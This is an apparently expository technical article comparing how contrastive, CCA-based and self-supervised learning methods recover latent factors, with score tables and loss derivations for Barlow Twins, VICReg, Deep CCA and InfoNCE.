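3DIdent is a set of computer-generated images of one object in varying positions, rotations and lighting. Roland Zimmermann created it for a 2021 paper, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, according to co-author Sharma's dissertation. Han and colleagues leave out the colour factors and use seven others: three for the object's position, three for its rotation and one for the position of a spotlight. One encoder receives the original colour image and the other receives a greyscale image.

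Because the set of images is fixed, the experimenters cannot render a new one for each pair. They take the factors of one scene, draw a related list of factors at random, and use the existing image whose factors are closest to that list. In most pairs, the second image's factors therefore differ slightly from those drawn, so the pairs only approximately follow the intended distribution. Training on 3DIdent takes 10,000 steps with 512 pairs each.

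### The scores

Two of the seven methods, SwAV and DGCCA, have not been described yet. SwAV is a self-supervised method that clusters images during training. It learns a set of prototype vectors and trains the encoder to predict from one view which prototypes the other view matches. DGCCA (deep generalised CCA) extends CCA to any number of views by looking for a single white representation that can be reproduced from every view.

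The table gives the average $R^2$ for the first encoder.

| Method | Gaussian synthetic data | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| W-MSE | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| SwAV | 33.0% | 22.5% |
| DGCCA | 21.9% | 0.4% |
| VICReg | 14.5% | 22.3% |

Multiplying each average by the number of factors expresses the explained variance as an equivalent number of factors. For VICReg, this is about 1.5 out of ten on the synthetic data and about 1.5 out of seven on 3DIdent. For Deep CCA, it is 9.9 out of ten and 6.8 out of seven.

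Han and colleagues whiten the learned representations after training, but this cannot recover a factor that a method has lost. Whitening is linear, and $R^2$ already accounts for any linear transformation.

For the same reason, a score of 99% is evidence that the factors were recovered up to an affine transformation, but not that each was recovered separately. Han and colleagues show the difference in a smaller experiment, where Deep CCA produces two outputs from data with two factors. They plot the whitened outputs and colour each point by the value of one true factor. The colours change smoothly, and the gradients for the two factors are nearly perpendicular, but both are tilted relative to the axes. Each output is therefore a mixture of the two factors, as the theorem allows.

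### Which directions are missing

The principal angles, again for the first encoder, show which methods lose whole directions.

| Method | Gaussian: mean | Gaussian: largest | 3DIdent: mean | 3DIdent: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | 5.1° | 8.9° | 8.3° | 11.1° |
| W-MSE | 5.1° | 7.8° | 8.8° | 14.0° |
| Barlow Twins | 33.9° | 89.4° | 17.4° | 73.7° |
| SwAV | 55.0° | 89.3° | 67.2° | 89.3° |
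| DGCCA | 67.2° | 89.3° | 87.7° | 90.0° |
| VICReg | 68.5° | 89.0° | 66.1° | 89.1° |

Deep CCA and W-MSE keep every direction. On the Gaussian data, the largest angle for Barlow Twins is 89°, so it misses at least one direction. Its $R^2$ of 79.4% alone is not enough to show this.

Barlow Twins' shortfall on 3DIdent seems to be confined to one direction. If the largest of seven angles is 73.7° and the mean is 17.4°, the other six average 8.0°, about the same as for Deep CCA. When factors are uncorrelated, the average $R^2$ equals the average squared cosine of the angles. Six angles of 8.0° and one of 73.7° would give 85.2%, the reported score. Barlow Twins appears to recover six directions about as well as Deep CCA, but to explain only about 8% of the variance in the seventh.

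The same arithmetic shows that the Gaussian results are inconsistent. Ten angles with a mean of 33.9° cannot produce an average $R^2$ above 71%, but the reported figure is 79.4%. The mean angle and the reported $R^2$ may come from different runs or samples, but neither indicates full recovery.

### Factors with other distributions

The remaining synthetic datasets replace the Gaussian factors with gamma, Poisson, negative binomial or hypergeometric ones. Barlow Twins scores lower on all four, while the scores of Deep CCA and W-MSE hardly change.

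| Method | Gaussian | Negative binomial | Gamma | Poisson | Hypergeometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep CCA | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| W-MSE | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 79.4% | 67.2% | 62.0% | 55.8% | 25.5% |
| SwAV | 33.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 36.4% | 12.9% |
| DGCCA | 21.9% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
| VICReg | 14.5% | 13.8% | 12.3% | 11.9% | 18.9% |

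The Poisson and negative binomial factors, like the gamma factors, have a correlation of 1/3 across the views. The strongest nonlinear term has a correlation of 1/6 for gamma and negative binomial factors and 1/9 for Poisson factors, so all three datasets comfortably meet the general form of dominance. The extended theorem therefore predicts Deep CCA's high scores.

It is less clear why Barlow Twins does worse on these three datasets. The experiment changes both the shape of the distribution and the strength of the correlations, which average 0.4 in the Gaussian data and are all 1/3 here, so either or both may matter. The ranking among the three is also uncertain, because the negative binomial and Poisson scores each have a standard deviation of almost six points across seeds. In every case, though, the largest angle for Barlow Twins is above 85°.

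### Whether the hypergeometric data fit the theorem

A hypergeometric factor can be pictured as two draws without replacement from a bag of $N$ balls, $M$ of which are marked. The first ball determines the factor's value in the first view, and the second ball determines its value in the second view. The value is 1 if the ball is marked and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues choose $N$ at random from 1 to 20 and $M$ from 1 to $N-1$, though $N=1$ would leave no possible value for $M$.

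Drawing a marked ball first makes a second marked ball less likely, so for a given bag the correlation between the views is negative:

$$\text{correlation} = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Only the size of the correlation matters for CCA, because one encoder can reverse its output to change the sign. With $N=2$, the two views are exact opposites and the correlation is −1, which violates the theorem's condition.

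Larger bags can violate the condition too. Any function of a two-valued variable is linear, so a binary factor has no second-degree term of its own, and the nonlinear functions that compete with the factors are products of different factors. Suppose two factors come from bags of three and four balls. Their correlations are 1/2 and 1/3 in size, so their product has a correlation of 1/6. A third factor from a bag of 20 has a correlation of 1/19 in size, so the product would displace it.

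If each factor keeps one bag throughout training and every bag size from 2 to 20 is equally likely, ten factors would satisfy dominance only about 18% of the time, by direct calculation. Otherwise, an ideal CCA encoder with ten outputs could lose a factor. But Deep CCA scores 98.9% with a largest angle of 8.6°, so it evidently kept all ten.

One explanation is that the experimenters drew a new bag for every pair, which their description does not rule out. A bag with many marked balls would then make both views more likely to be 1. On average, this would outweigh the negative effect and give all ten factors the same positive correlation of about 0.08, which satisfies dominance. We don't know which procedure they used, so we cannot treat the high score as confirming the theorem for hypergeometric factors. Han and colleagues also leave this distribution out of their two-factor plots because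 the representation collapsed after whitening.

### When Deep CCA begins to fail

Han and colleagues tested the first step of their proof, which replaces encoders of observations with functions of the factors. They trained one pair of Deep CCA encoders on observations and another directly on the true factors. If the step is right, the two pairs should agree up to rotation. The median orbit distance between them stayed below 0.2, which is small compared with the total variance of ten in each whitened representation. The canonical correlations of the two pairs differed by less than 0.01.

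The most direct test of the theorem varies the dominance ratio $\rho_d/\rho_1^2$, which the theorem requires to be above 1 and which equals 1.2 in the main Gaussian experiment. When the ratio was below 1, the largest principal angle stayed large, so at least one direction was missing. When it was above 1, Deep CCA could recover every direction. The average $R^2$ rose more gradually, especially with many factors, as expected, since losing one direction then has little effect on the average.

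The theorem holds for any number of factors, but in training, Deep CCA worked well with 2, 10 and 20 factors and less well with 30 and 40. With these larger numbers, it still recovered many directions, but the angles for the rest grew and varied more between seeds. One possible reason is that the number of competing nonlinear terms grows quickly. Ten factors have 55 second-degree terms, while 40 factors have 820. If the correlations still range from 0.3 to 0.5, the strongest of these terms are only slightly less correlated across the views than the weakest factor, so small training errors could let some of them into the learned representation.

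In the experiments with a fixed dataset, $R^2$ for ten factors rose steadily with the number of pairs and exceeded 90% at 500,000 pairs. The orbit distance from the encoders trained on unlimited data fell almost to zero. These results agree with the consistency theorem and suggest that even a clean problem with ten factors requires a large dataset.

In practice, nobody knows how many factors there are, so people may choose the wrong number of outputs. Choosing too many did little harm. With 13 outputs for ten factors, Deep CCA scored 98.9% on the Gaussian data and at least 98.5% on the others. Han and colleagues leave the role of the extra outputs open, but the ranking in their proof suggests that, for Gaussian factors, the three extra outputs should hold second-degree terms.

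Too few outputs caused more trouble. With seven outputs for ten factors, Deep CCA recovered at most four directions accurately. The ranking predicts that an ideal encoder would recover the seven most stable directions, because the seventh-largest correlation is about 0.37, well above the 0.25 of the strongest nonlinear term. But neighbouring correlations differ by only about 0.02, so choosing the seventh direction over the eighth barely improves the training objective. Han and colleagues make no general claim about recovery with too few outputs.

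### Whether whitening explains the ranking

The CCA methods do not consistently outperform the self-supervised ones. W-MSE, which is self-supervised, does about as well as Deep CCA. DGCCA is a CCA method but recovers almost nothing on 3DIdent.

Han and colleagues attribute the difference to whitening. Deep CCA and W-MSE both whiten the outputs of each encoder explicitly. DGCCA instead requires the shared representation to be white. If $w$ is that shared representation, and $L$ and $L'$ are linear maps, DGCCA minimises

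$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w - Lz\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|w - L'z'\|^2,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the centred outputs of the two encoders. For two encoders whose $d$ outputs are not redundant, the best choice of $w$, $L$ and $L'$ reduces this loss to

$$d - \sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k,$$

where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the canonical correlations between the outputs. Minimising it is the same as maximising the Deep CCA objective. With two views, DGCCA and Deep CCA therefore have the same ideal solution, up to a linear step, but their scores on the Gaussian data differ by more than 77 points.

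DGCCA's ideal solution would recover the factors, so its failure must come from training or implementation. Whitening each encoder's outputs may make the solution easier to find. DGCCA's failure also makes the other low scores harder to interpret, since a method can fail either because its loss favours a representation with missing factors or because training never reaches the best representation.

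The settings for Barlow Twins and VICReg add to the uncertainty. Han and colleagues say they used the official code and the original papers' default settings for every baseline, but they don't list the loss weights or describe any tuning for ten outputs. All six methods also used a learning rate of 0.0001, which may not have suited each of them.

Default weights chosen for image classification may suit this task badly. With only ten outputs, the default weight makes the decorrelation penalty of Barlow Twins very weak. The default for VICReg is ambiguous because the published formula and the pseudocode weight the agreement term differently. The weights actually used may be in the first author's public Python repository for the paper on GitHub.

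The comparison is therefore good evidence that Deep CCA and W-MSE can recover the factors under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about what soft penalties can achieve, because the ablations change the data and the number of outputs for Deep CCA but never the loss weights of Barlow Twins or VICReg.

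## Why soft penalties can lose factors that whitening keeps

The low scores of Barlow Twins and VICReg could come from training or from the losses. We can calculate whether the losses are responsible, because they depend only on the variances and covariances of the outputs.

The problem appears even with two independent standard Gaussian factors and two-output encoders. Factor $s_1$ has a correlation of 0.5 across the views and $s_2$ has a correlation of 0.3, the strongest and weakest correlations in Han and colleagues' Gaussian data. These correlations satisfy first-order dominance, so Deep CCA's ideal encoders recover both factors.

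### Why W-MSE cannot use a factor twice

When outputs are not divided by their length, W-MSE minimises the distance $2d - 2\operatorname{tr}\Gamma$, where $\operatorname{tr}\Gamma$ is the sum of the correlations between matching outputs. With one factor per output, this sum is 0.8 and the distance is 2.4. If both outputs could equal $s_1$, the sum would be 1 and the distance would be 2.0.

The distance alone therefore favours duplicating the stronger factor, but whitening rules this out, as Han and colleagues note for CCA. Barlow Twins and VICReg also reward agreement between the views, but they penalise duplication rather than ruling it out, and the penalty may be too weak to prevent it.

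### VICReg finds the right directions, but perhaps too few

Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, work out the form of VICReg's best solution when the encoders are linear. They show that any pair of linear encoders can be split into two steps. The first turns each view into white coordinates, each correlated only with its counterpart in the other view. The second mixes these coordinates into the outputs with a matrix $T$, which has a row for each coordinate and a column for each output.

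If both encoders use the same $T$, the covariance matrix within each view is $T^\top T$. The variance and covariance penalties depend only on this matrix. The correlations between the views enter the loss only through

$$\operatorname{tr}\Gamma = \sum_r \rho_r \,\|T_r\|^2,$$

where $\rho_r$ is the correlation of coordinate $r$ across the views and $T_r$ is its row in $T$. Now keep $T$ fixed and replace the coordinates with more strongly correlated ones. The penalties stay the same and the agreement improves, so the loss falls. The best possible coordinates are the ones CCA finds, and VICReg's optimum must therefore use the leading CCA directions.

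However, this argument allows a row of $T$ to be zero. The outputs then omit the corresponding direction, so making it more correlated would not change the loss. Chapman and colleagues conclude that VICReg's optimal outputs span a CCA subspace that may have fewer dimensions than there are outputs.

Allowing different mixing matrices $T$ and $T'$ for the two views does not lower the minimum loss. The loss for such a pair is at least the average of the losses from using $T$ for both views and $T'$ for both, so one of these two choices is at least as good. The proof covers the global minimum with unlimited data and requires the leading $d$ canonical correlations to be positive. For a single encoder shared by both views, it also requires the views to be independent random alterations of the same original.

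The result extends partly to neural networks. If a network ends in a linear layer, that layer must be an optimal linear encoder of the layer before it. If the factors are Gaussian, the Hermite expansion also lets us write any nonlinear encoder as a linear one acting on an infinite list of basis functions. Under first-order dominance, the linear terms come first on that list, so an ideal VICReg encoder with no more outputs than factors would drop weak factors but not distort the ones it kept.

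*Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) had connected this kind of training to spectral embedding, which computes a representation from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix describing how the examples are related. Chapman and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive earlier account of how VICReg and Barlow Twins relate to CCA. They add that it covers only some of VICReg's possible weights, seems incomplete for Barlow Twins and does not discuss the number of dimensions. That last omission matters here because VICReg's outputs can be copies of one another, unlike distinct eigenvectors.

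### What is proved for Barlow Twins

Barlow Twins is harder to analyse because it fixes the variance of each output and penalises correlations between different outputs across the two views instead of within each view. Increasing one output's correlation across the views can therefore also increase the penalty.

The claim that Barlow Twins finds CCA directions is well supported but still a conjecture. For a shared linear encoder, Chapman and colleagues prove all but one step, which is that a subspace can be rotated towards the leading CCA directions without any of its correlations falling along the way. This would follow from a matrix inequality that they checked on many random examples but could not prove. For two separate encoders, they also need the best solution to use the same mixing matrix for both views. This was true in their small simulations, but they have no proof.

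They do prove that a shared encoder can lose a direction. With two outputs and two directions, both outputs copy the stronger direction whenever the off-diagonal weight $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda < \frac{2(1-\rho_1)(\rho_1-\rho_2)}{(3\rho_1-\rho_2)(\rho_1+\rho_2)}.$$

For correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, the bound is 0.208. The published weight is 0.005.

### Two factors and two outputs

The losses themselves show how large the gap is. With one factor per output, the Barlow Twins loss is

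$$(1-0.5)^2 + (1-0.3)^2 = 0.74.$$

If both outputs copy $s_1$, it is

$$2(1-0.5)^2 + 2\lambda(0.5)^2 = 0.5 + 0.5\lambda,$$

or 0.5025 at the published weight. The second factor disappears from the representation, and a perfect optimiser would make sure of it.

These two losses are equal at $\lambda = 0.48$, but the second factor returns earlier, because the outputs can also mix the factors. Let them be $\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2$ and $\cos\theta\, s_1 - \sin\theta\, s_2$, and write $u = \sin^2\theta$. The loss becomes

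$$2(0.5 + 0.2u)^2 + 2\lambda(0.5 - 0.8u)^2.$$

At $u=0$, where both outputs are copies, the slope is $0.4 - 1.6\lambda$, so adding a little of $s_2$ lowers the loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. The outputs remain correlated, but they are now different mixtures, so a linear regression can recover both factors from them. (The bound of 0.208 is slightly lower than 0.25 because it is sufficient to guarantee copying but is not the exact threshold.) When $\lambda$ is above about 1.13, the best solution has one factor per output.

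VICReg has an additional freedom, since its outputs can shrink. In the pseudocode version, which averages the agreement term over the outputs, an output with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ that carries a factor with correlation $\rho$ contributes

$$25\left[\sigma^2(1-\rho) + (1-\sigma)\right]$$

to the loss, ignoring the tiny constant inside the square root. The best scale is $\sigma = 1/(2(1-\rho))$ when this is at most 1. The contribution is then 12.5 for $s_1$ and 16.1 for $s_2$, or 28.6 in total. Two copies of $s_1$ would cost 25 without the covariance penalty. With the penalty, and with both outputs shrunk to a standard deviation of 0.89, they cost 26.6. Duplicating the stronger factor adds about 1.6 to the loss, while switching one output to the weaker factor adds 3.6.

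The published formula gives the agreement term twice as much relative weight here, which makes the loss 39.3 for separate factors and 37.6 for copies. Copies have the lower loss with either normalisation.

A larger decorrelation weight changes the result in all three cases. The table gives the ranges for this example, with VICReg's other two weights kept at 25.

| Loss | Published weight | Both outputs copy $s_1$ | Outputs mix both factors | One factor per output |
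|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.005 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.13 | above 1.13 |
| VICReg, pseudocode | 1 | below 1.8 | 1.8 to 5.25 | above 5.25 |
| VICReg, formula | 1 | below 14.4 | 14.4 to 42 | above 42 |

Chapman and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for VICReg's outputs to collapse onto one direction. The published weights do not meet it in this example, but collapse can occur without it, so the direct minimisation is needed to show that copying is still optimal.

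### Ten outputs and the measured scores

The number of outputs matters as much as the weight. For Barlow Twins with $d$ outputs, an even number, the same kind of calculation shows that copying the strongest direction everywhere is optimal up to

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\rho_1)(\rho_1-\rho_2)}{\rho_1\left[(d-1)\rho_1+\rho_2\right]}.$$

This assumes that the two encoders mirror each other at the optimum, which is consistent with the simulations by Chapman and colleagues. With correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.25 for two outputs to about 0.00005 for the 8,192 outputs used on ImageNet. Each extra copy adds a penalty for every other copy, so duplication is heavily penalized in a wide representation. The default weight is a hundred times the threshold at 8,192 outputs and a fiftieth of it at two.

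In Han and colleagues' Gaussian data, with ten factors and ten outputs, the two strongest correlations differ by only 0.022, so the encoder starts to keep the second direction at a weight of 0.0045. The default weight is 0.005, just above this threshold. At that weight, an ideal Barlow Twins encoder would keep a small amount of the second direction and nothing of the other eight. Keeping all ten would require a weight of about 0.4.

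For VICReg, let $v_r$ be the total variance that the ten outputs devote to direction $r$. At the optimum, any two directions that survive satisfy

$$v_r - v_q = \frac{w}{2}\,(\rho_r - \rho_q),$$

where $w$ is the weight of agreement relative to decorrelation once both are summed over the outputs. If this rule would give a direction negative variance, the encoder drops it.

In the pseudocode version, $w$ is 25, so each direction gets 0.28 less variance than the one before it. The outputs have a total variance of about 7.2, which is enough for seven directions. In the formula, $w$ is 250 and the step between directions is 2.8. The heavier agreement term also shrinks every output to a standard deviation of about 0.1, leaving a total variance of only 0.1, all of which goes to the strongest direction.

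An encoder that keeps $k$ of the ten directions would have an average $R^2$ of $10k\%$, which we can compare with the measured scores.

| Loss at published weights | Directions kept at the optimum | Implied R² | Measured R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 2 | 20% | 79.4% |
| VICReg, pseudocode | 7 | 70% | 14.5% |
| VICReg, formula | 1 | 10% | 14.5% |

These predictions are calculated from the published losses and are not findings of Han and colleagues. They fit the general pattern of missing directions, but their fit to the actual scores is mixed. VICReg's score is close to the prediction from the formula and far below the prediction from the pseudocode. If the experiment used the pseudocode's weighting, most of VICReg's failure must have come from training.

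Barlow Twins did much better than the optimum of its loss at the default weight. Its outputs start out different, and training may have ended before they merged. Another possible reason is that the experiment used a larger weight. At weights between roughly 0.20 and 0.28, the optimum would keep eight directions and score 80%. Training both methods again with several decorrelation weights would help separate these explanations. If the losses are responsible, the missing directions should return as the weight rises.

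### What normalisation does in Barlow Twins

*Deciphering Barlow Twins* (Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) argues that the method works because it divides covariances by the outputs' standard deviations, not because it reduces redundancy. The paper supports this with a mathematical argument but no experiments.

In the usual image setup, a large network (the backbone) feeds a smaller one (the projector), and the loss applies to the projector's outputs. Both views come from the same set of random alterations, so the cross-covariance matrix of the backbone's outputs, averaged over all images and alterations, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If none of the eigenvalues is zero, a linear projector can turn this matrix into the identity. Without normalisation, the Barlow Twins loss would then reach its minimum of zero even if the backbone's weights were random, so the backbone would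 have almost nothing to learn from the loss.

The two-factor example shows the same weakness. Without normalisation, multiplying $s_1$ by 1.41 and $s_2$ by 1.83 gives each a cross-covariance of 1, and the loss is zero. But the loss is also zero if we replace $s_2$ with the second-degree Hermite polynomial of $s_1$, multiplied by 2. The unnormalised loss does not favour copies, but minimising it can return a nonlinear function of $s_1$ in place of $s_2$.

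With normalisation, rescaling no longer helps. Hansen and colleagues show that the loss can then reach zero only if each output is the same for every altered version, or view, of an image. They conclude that Barlow Twins has the same minima as methods that directly minimise the distance between views.

This equivalence holds only where perfect agreement is possible. In Han and colleagues' data, every factor changes between the views, and no nonconstant function of the Gaussian factors can have a between-view correlation above 0.5. The loss therefore cannot reach zero, and its minimum depends on how it weights agreement against decorrelation. Because of normalisation, encoding a stable factor lowers the loss more than encoding an unstable one, which helps rank the factors. But when the decorrelation penalty is weak, encoding a stable factor a second time also lowers the loss more than encoding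 an unstable factor for the first time.

### A soft loss that keeps every factor

Exact whitening is not the only way to prevent this. Chapman and colleagues propose a loss called SSL-EY (the letters stand for self-supervised learning and Eckhart–Young, after the matrix inequality behind it). It has no constraint and no weights to tune:

$$-4\operatorname{tr}\Gamma + \|\Sigma_z + \Sigma_{z'}\|_F^2,$$

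where the second term is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. For linear encoders, the minimum is minus the sum of the $d$ largest squared canonical correlations. The encoders reach it only by using $d$ different CCA directions, provided that all $d$ correlations are positive.

In the two-factor example, this loss is $-(0.5^2+0.3^2) = -0.34$ for separate factors and at best $-0.25$ for two copies of $s_1$. The optimal outputs have variances of 0.25 and 0.15, so they are not white, but a linear step can whiten them afterwards. Squaring the correlations does not change their order, so under the conditions of the CCA theorem the ideal encoders for this loss would recover the factors up to an affine map. The risk to the weaker factor in Barlow Twins and VICReg therefore comes from the form and weighting of their penalties, rather than from softness alone.

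Chapman and colleagues compared SSL-EY with Barlow Twins and VICReg on image classification, where the true factors are unknown. They trained all three methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, using settings tuned for Barlow Twins to train SSL-EY. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 92.1% accuracy with Barlow Twins, 91.7% with VICReg and 91.4% with SSL-EY. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 71.4%, 68.6% and 67.5%. SSL-EY is guaranteed to keep every direction in the linear case, but it scored lowest on both datasets. Its accuracy was more stable than that of the other two methods as the number of outputs fell.

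## Three views, with a contrastive method added

Han, Matthes and Shen followed their two-view comparison with one in which every scene has three views. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) proves a recovery theorem for this setting and tests four methods: generalised CCA, which extends Deep CCA to several views, W-MSE, Barlow Twins and InfoNCE. Barlow Twins again missed at least one direction. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, did as well as generalised CCA and W-MSE, although it involves no explicit whitening. The comparison leaves out VICReg, so the evidence for VICReg's low scores still comes only from the two-view experiments.

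### Shared variables and private noise

In the three-view model, the factors of view $i$ are

$$s_i = A_i c + \epsilon_i,$$

where $c$ is a list of variables common to all views, $A_i$ is a fixed matrix for that view and $\epsilon_i$ is private noise. The entries of $c$ and $\epsilon_i$ are independent with variance one, and Gaussian in the main theorem. If someone photographs the mug outdoors, $c$ might contain the height of the sun and the cloud cover, and the brightness and colour of the light would each depend on both.

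No method can recover $A_i$, because rotating $c$ and adjusting $A_i$ to match gives an equally good description of the same factors. But this change doesn't affect which directions of $s_i$ correlate with another view, and the theorem is about recovering the subspace that these directions span. The number of directions that views $i$ and $j$ share is the rank of $A_iA_j^\top$. The jointly shared subspace of view $i$ consists of the directions it shares with every other view.

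Han and colleagues describe the method as discarding private noise, but it can discard only directions that contain nothing but noise, because the encoder recovers directions of $s_i$, not of $c$. If a factor is $c + \epsilon_i$, half of its variance is noise, and a perfect encoder still returns $c + \epsilon_i$.

### What all the views share

Generalised CCA sums the canonical correlations for every pair of views. With three views there are three pairs, and each encoder appears in two of them.

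In the main theorem, the number of outputs grows without limit. Each encoder can then output every function of its view that correlates with any other view, so all three pairs can reach their two-view optimum at once. The outputs for view 1 contain everything it shares with view 2 and everything it shares with view 3, and some linear map of these outputs gives the overlap between the two, up to rotation.

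The outputs include directions that only two views share, even though Han and colleagues call the objective an "intersection filter". A separate step can remove these directions by averaging the projections $\Pi_{ij}$ onto the subspaces that view $i$ shares with each other view $j$. Directions that lie in every one of these subspaces have eigenvalue 1 under the average, and keeping only those directions gives the jointly shared subspace. With three views, a direction that view 1 shares with view 2, but that is perpendicular to everything view 1 shares with view 3, has eigenvalue 1/2 and is removed.

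For a limited number of outputs, the paper says that the result follows as it does for two views. There, the conditions are first-order dominance and at least as many outputs as the pair has shared directions. A small example shows that these conditions are not enough for three views. Suppose each view has three independent factors:

- one with a correlation of 0.18 with its counterpart in both other views;
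- one with a correlation of 0.4 with a counterpart in only one of the other views;
- one with a correlation of 0.4 with a counterpart in only the remaining view.

Each pair of views then has canonical correlations of 0.4 and 0.18, which satisfy dominance because 0.18 exceeds 0.16. With two outputs per encoder, keeping the two stronger factors in each view gives a total of $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, while keeping the factor common to all three views gives at most 1.14. The optimum therefore excludes the only factor that all the views share. A third output would allow each encoder to keep it as well, so an encoder needs enough outputs for every factor its view shares with any other view.

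### Sample size and the spectral gap

The paper also bounds the error from estimating correlations with $n$ samples. Let $R$ be the true cross-covariance matrix between the whitened outputs for two views and $\hat R$ its estimate. With $N$ views and $d$ outputs, the following holds for all pairs at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\|\hat R - R\| \le C K^2 \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

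where $K$ limits how often the whitened outputs take extreme values and $C$ is an unspecified constant. If this error is at most half the spectral gap $\Delta$, the largest angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true subspaces satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\,\|\hat R - R\|}{\Delta}.$$

The spectral gap is the weakest correlation in the shared subspace minus the strongest correlation outside it. Under dominance, the gap is at least $\rho_r - \rho_1^2$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_r$ are the strongest and weakest canonical correlations of the shared factors.

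Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and so does keeping the same error when the gap halves. With correlations from 0.3 to 0.5, the guaranteed gap is only 0.05. Raising the weakest correlation to 0.35 would double the gap and cut the required sample to a quarter. Finding the overlap between subspaces depends on a second gap, $\Gamma$, between 1 and the next eigenvalue of the averaged projection. This step can multiply the error by up to $2/\Gamma$, so directions that are almost common to all views are hard to exclude.

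These bounds apply to fixed encoders. They do not cover how much data a network needs to learn to undo the generator, which may well be the harder part.

### The comparison

The synthetic data have five shared variables and five factors per view, and each encoder has five outputs. Each view has its own generator and encoder. The second dataset is a version of 3DIdent, the rendered images from the two-view comparison, with 11 factors and 11 outputs. The table gives the range of principal angles across the three encoders for Gaussian factors, averaged over five seeds.

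| Method | Synthetic: mean | Synthetic: largest | 3DIdent: mean | 3DIdent: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised CCA | 4.9–5.0° | 7.9–8.1° | 7.8–7.9° | 10.5° |
| W-MSE | 4.9–5.1° | 8.0–8.3° | 7.9–8.2° | 10.9–11.2° |
| InfoNCE | 4.9–5.1° | 8.0–8.4° | 8.0–8.1° | 10.9–11.4° |
| Barlow Twins | 31.9–34.1° | 81.2–86.4° | 34.2–36.2° | 82.8–88.1° |

The results are best read as a three-way tie between generalised CCA, W-MSE and InfoNCE, although Han and colleagues write that generalised CCA consistently has the lowest error. Their synthetic results do not support that claim, since generalised CCA has the lowest mean angle only in the first view, with W-MSE lowest in the second and InfoNCE in the third. On 3DIdent, generalised CCA is lowest in every view, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.07° to 0.23°, about the size of the variation between seeds. With negative binomial factors, InfoNCE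 has the lowest mean angle in all three views.

Barlow Twins misses one direction and also recovers the others less accurately. Excluding the largest angle, the first encoder's remaining angles average 21° on the synthetic data (four angles) and 29° on 3DIdent (ten angles). In the two-view test on 3DIdent, the remaining angles averaged only 8°. The paper lists no loss weights, so a weak decorrelation penalty may again be responsible.

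Barlow Twins is much less sensitive to the shape of the factors' distribution here than it was with two views. Its mean angles stay between 31.7° and 34.5° for Poisson, negative binomial and gamma variables. The linear mixing may explain this, because each factor is now a sum of several independent variables and so is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

The experiments do not test whether generalised CCA can separate what all views share from what only some share. The mixing matrices have full rank, so all the views share every direction and there is nothing to filter out. Han and colleagues leave the case where only some views share a direction to future work.

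The paper repeats the two-view test of first-order dominance for generalised CCA and finds the same result. Once the ratio $\rho_d/\rho_1^2$ passes 1, both the mean and the largest angle fall sharply, and the change is more abrupt with fewer factors. Using two more outputs than factors does little harm, with mean angles of about 5.5°. With one output fewer than factors, the encoder recovers several directions well but not all.

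### Why a contrastive loss can match CCA

InfoNCE trains the encoder to pick out an observation's true partner from a line-up. For a representation $z$, its partner $z'$ and $M$ unrelated examples $z_1^-, \dots, z_M^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-\delta(z,z')}}{e^{-\delta(z,z')} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-\delta(z,z_m^-)}},$$

where $\delta$ measures dissimilarity, for example by squared distance. The loss is low when the partner is much closer than the unrelated examples. These examples are called negatives, and they take over the job that whitening does in CCA.

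*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) makes the connection explicit. If the outputs are Gaussian and the batch is very large, InfoNCE with squared distance becomes, apart from a constant,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|^2 - \tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma_z+\varepsilon I) - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_z(\Sigma_z+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{2t},$$

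where $t$ sets how strongly distances count. The first term rewards agreement and the other two reward outputs that spread out in every direction.

We can apply this loss to the two-factor example, in which Barlow Twins and VICReg prefer to copy the stronger factor at their published weights. An output with variance $v$ that carries a factor with correlation $\rho$ contributes

$$u(1-\rho) - \tfrac12\log(1+u) - \tfrac12\,\frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\varepsilon}.$$

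The slope at $u=0$ is $-\rho$, so giving a missing factor a little variance lowers the loss whenever its correlation is positive, however weak the factor and whatever the value of $t$. Two copies of $s_1$ leave one output direction empty, and filling it with $s_2$ lowers the loss. This calculation covers only Gaussian outputs, so ruling out nonlinear functions of $s_1$ requires a recovery theorem.

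### Recovery from matching distances

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves such a theorem for factors spread uniformly over a sphere. Given $s$, the partner's factors $s'$ must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, whose density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, s^\top s'}$ and falls off equally in every direction around $s$. The outputs also lie on a sphere, and the loss compares them by their dot product.

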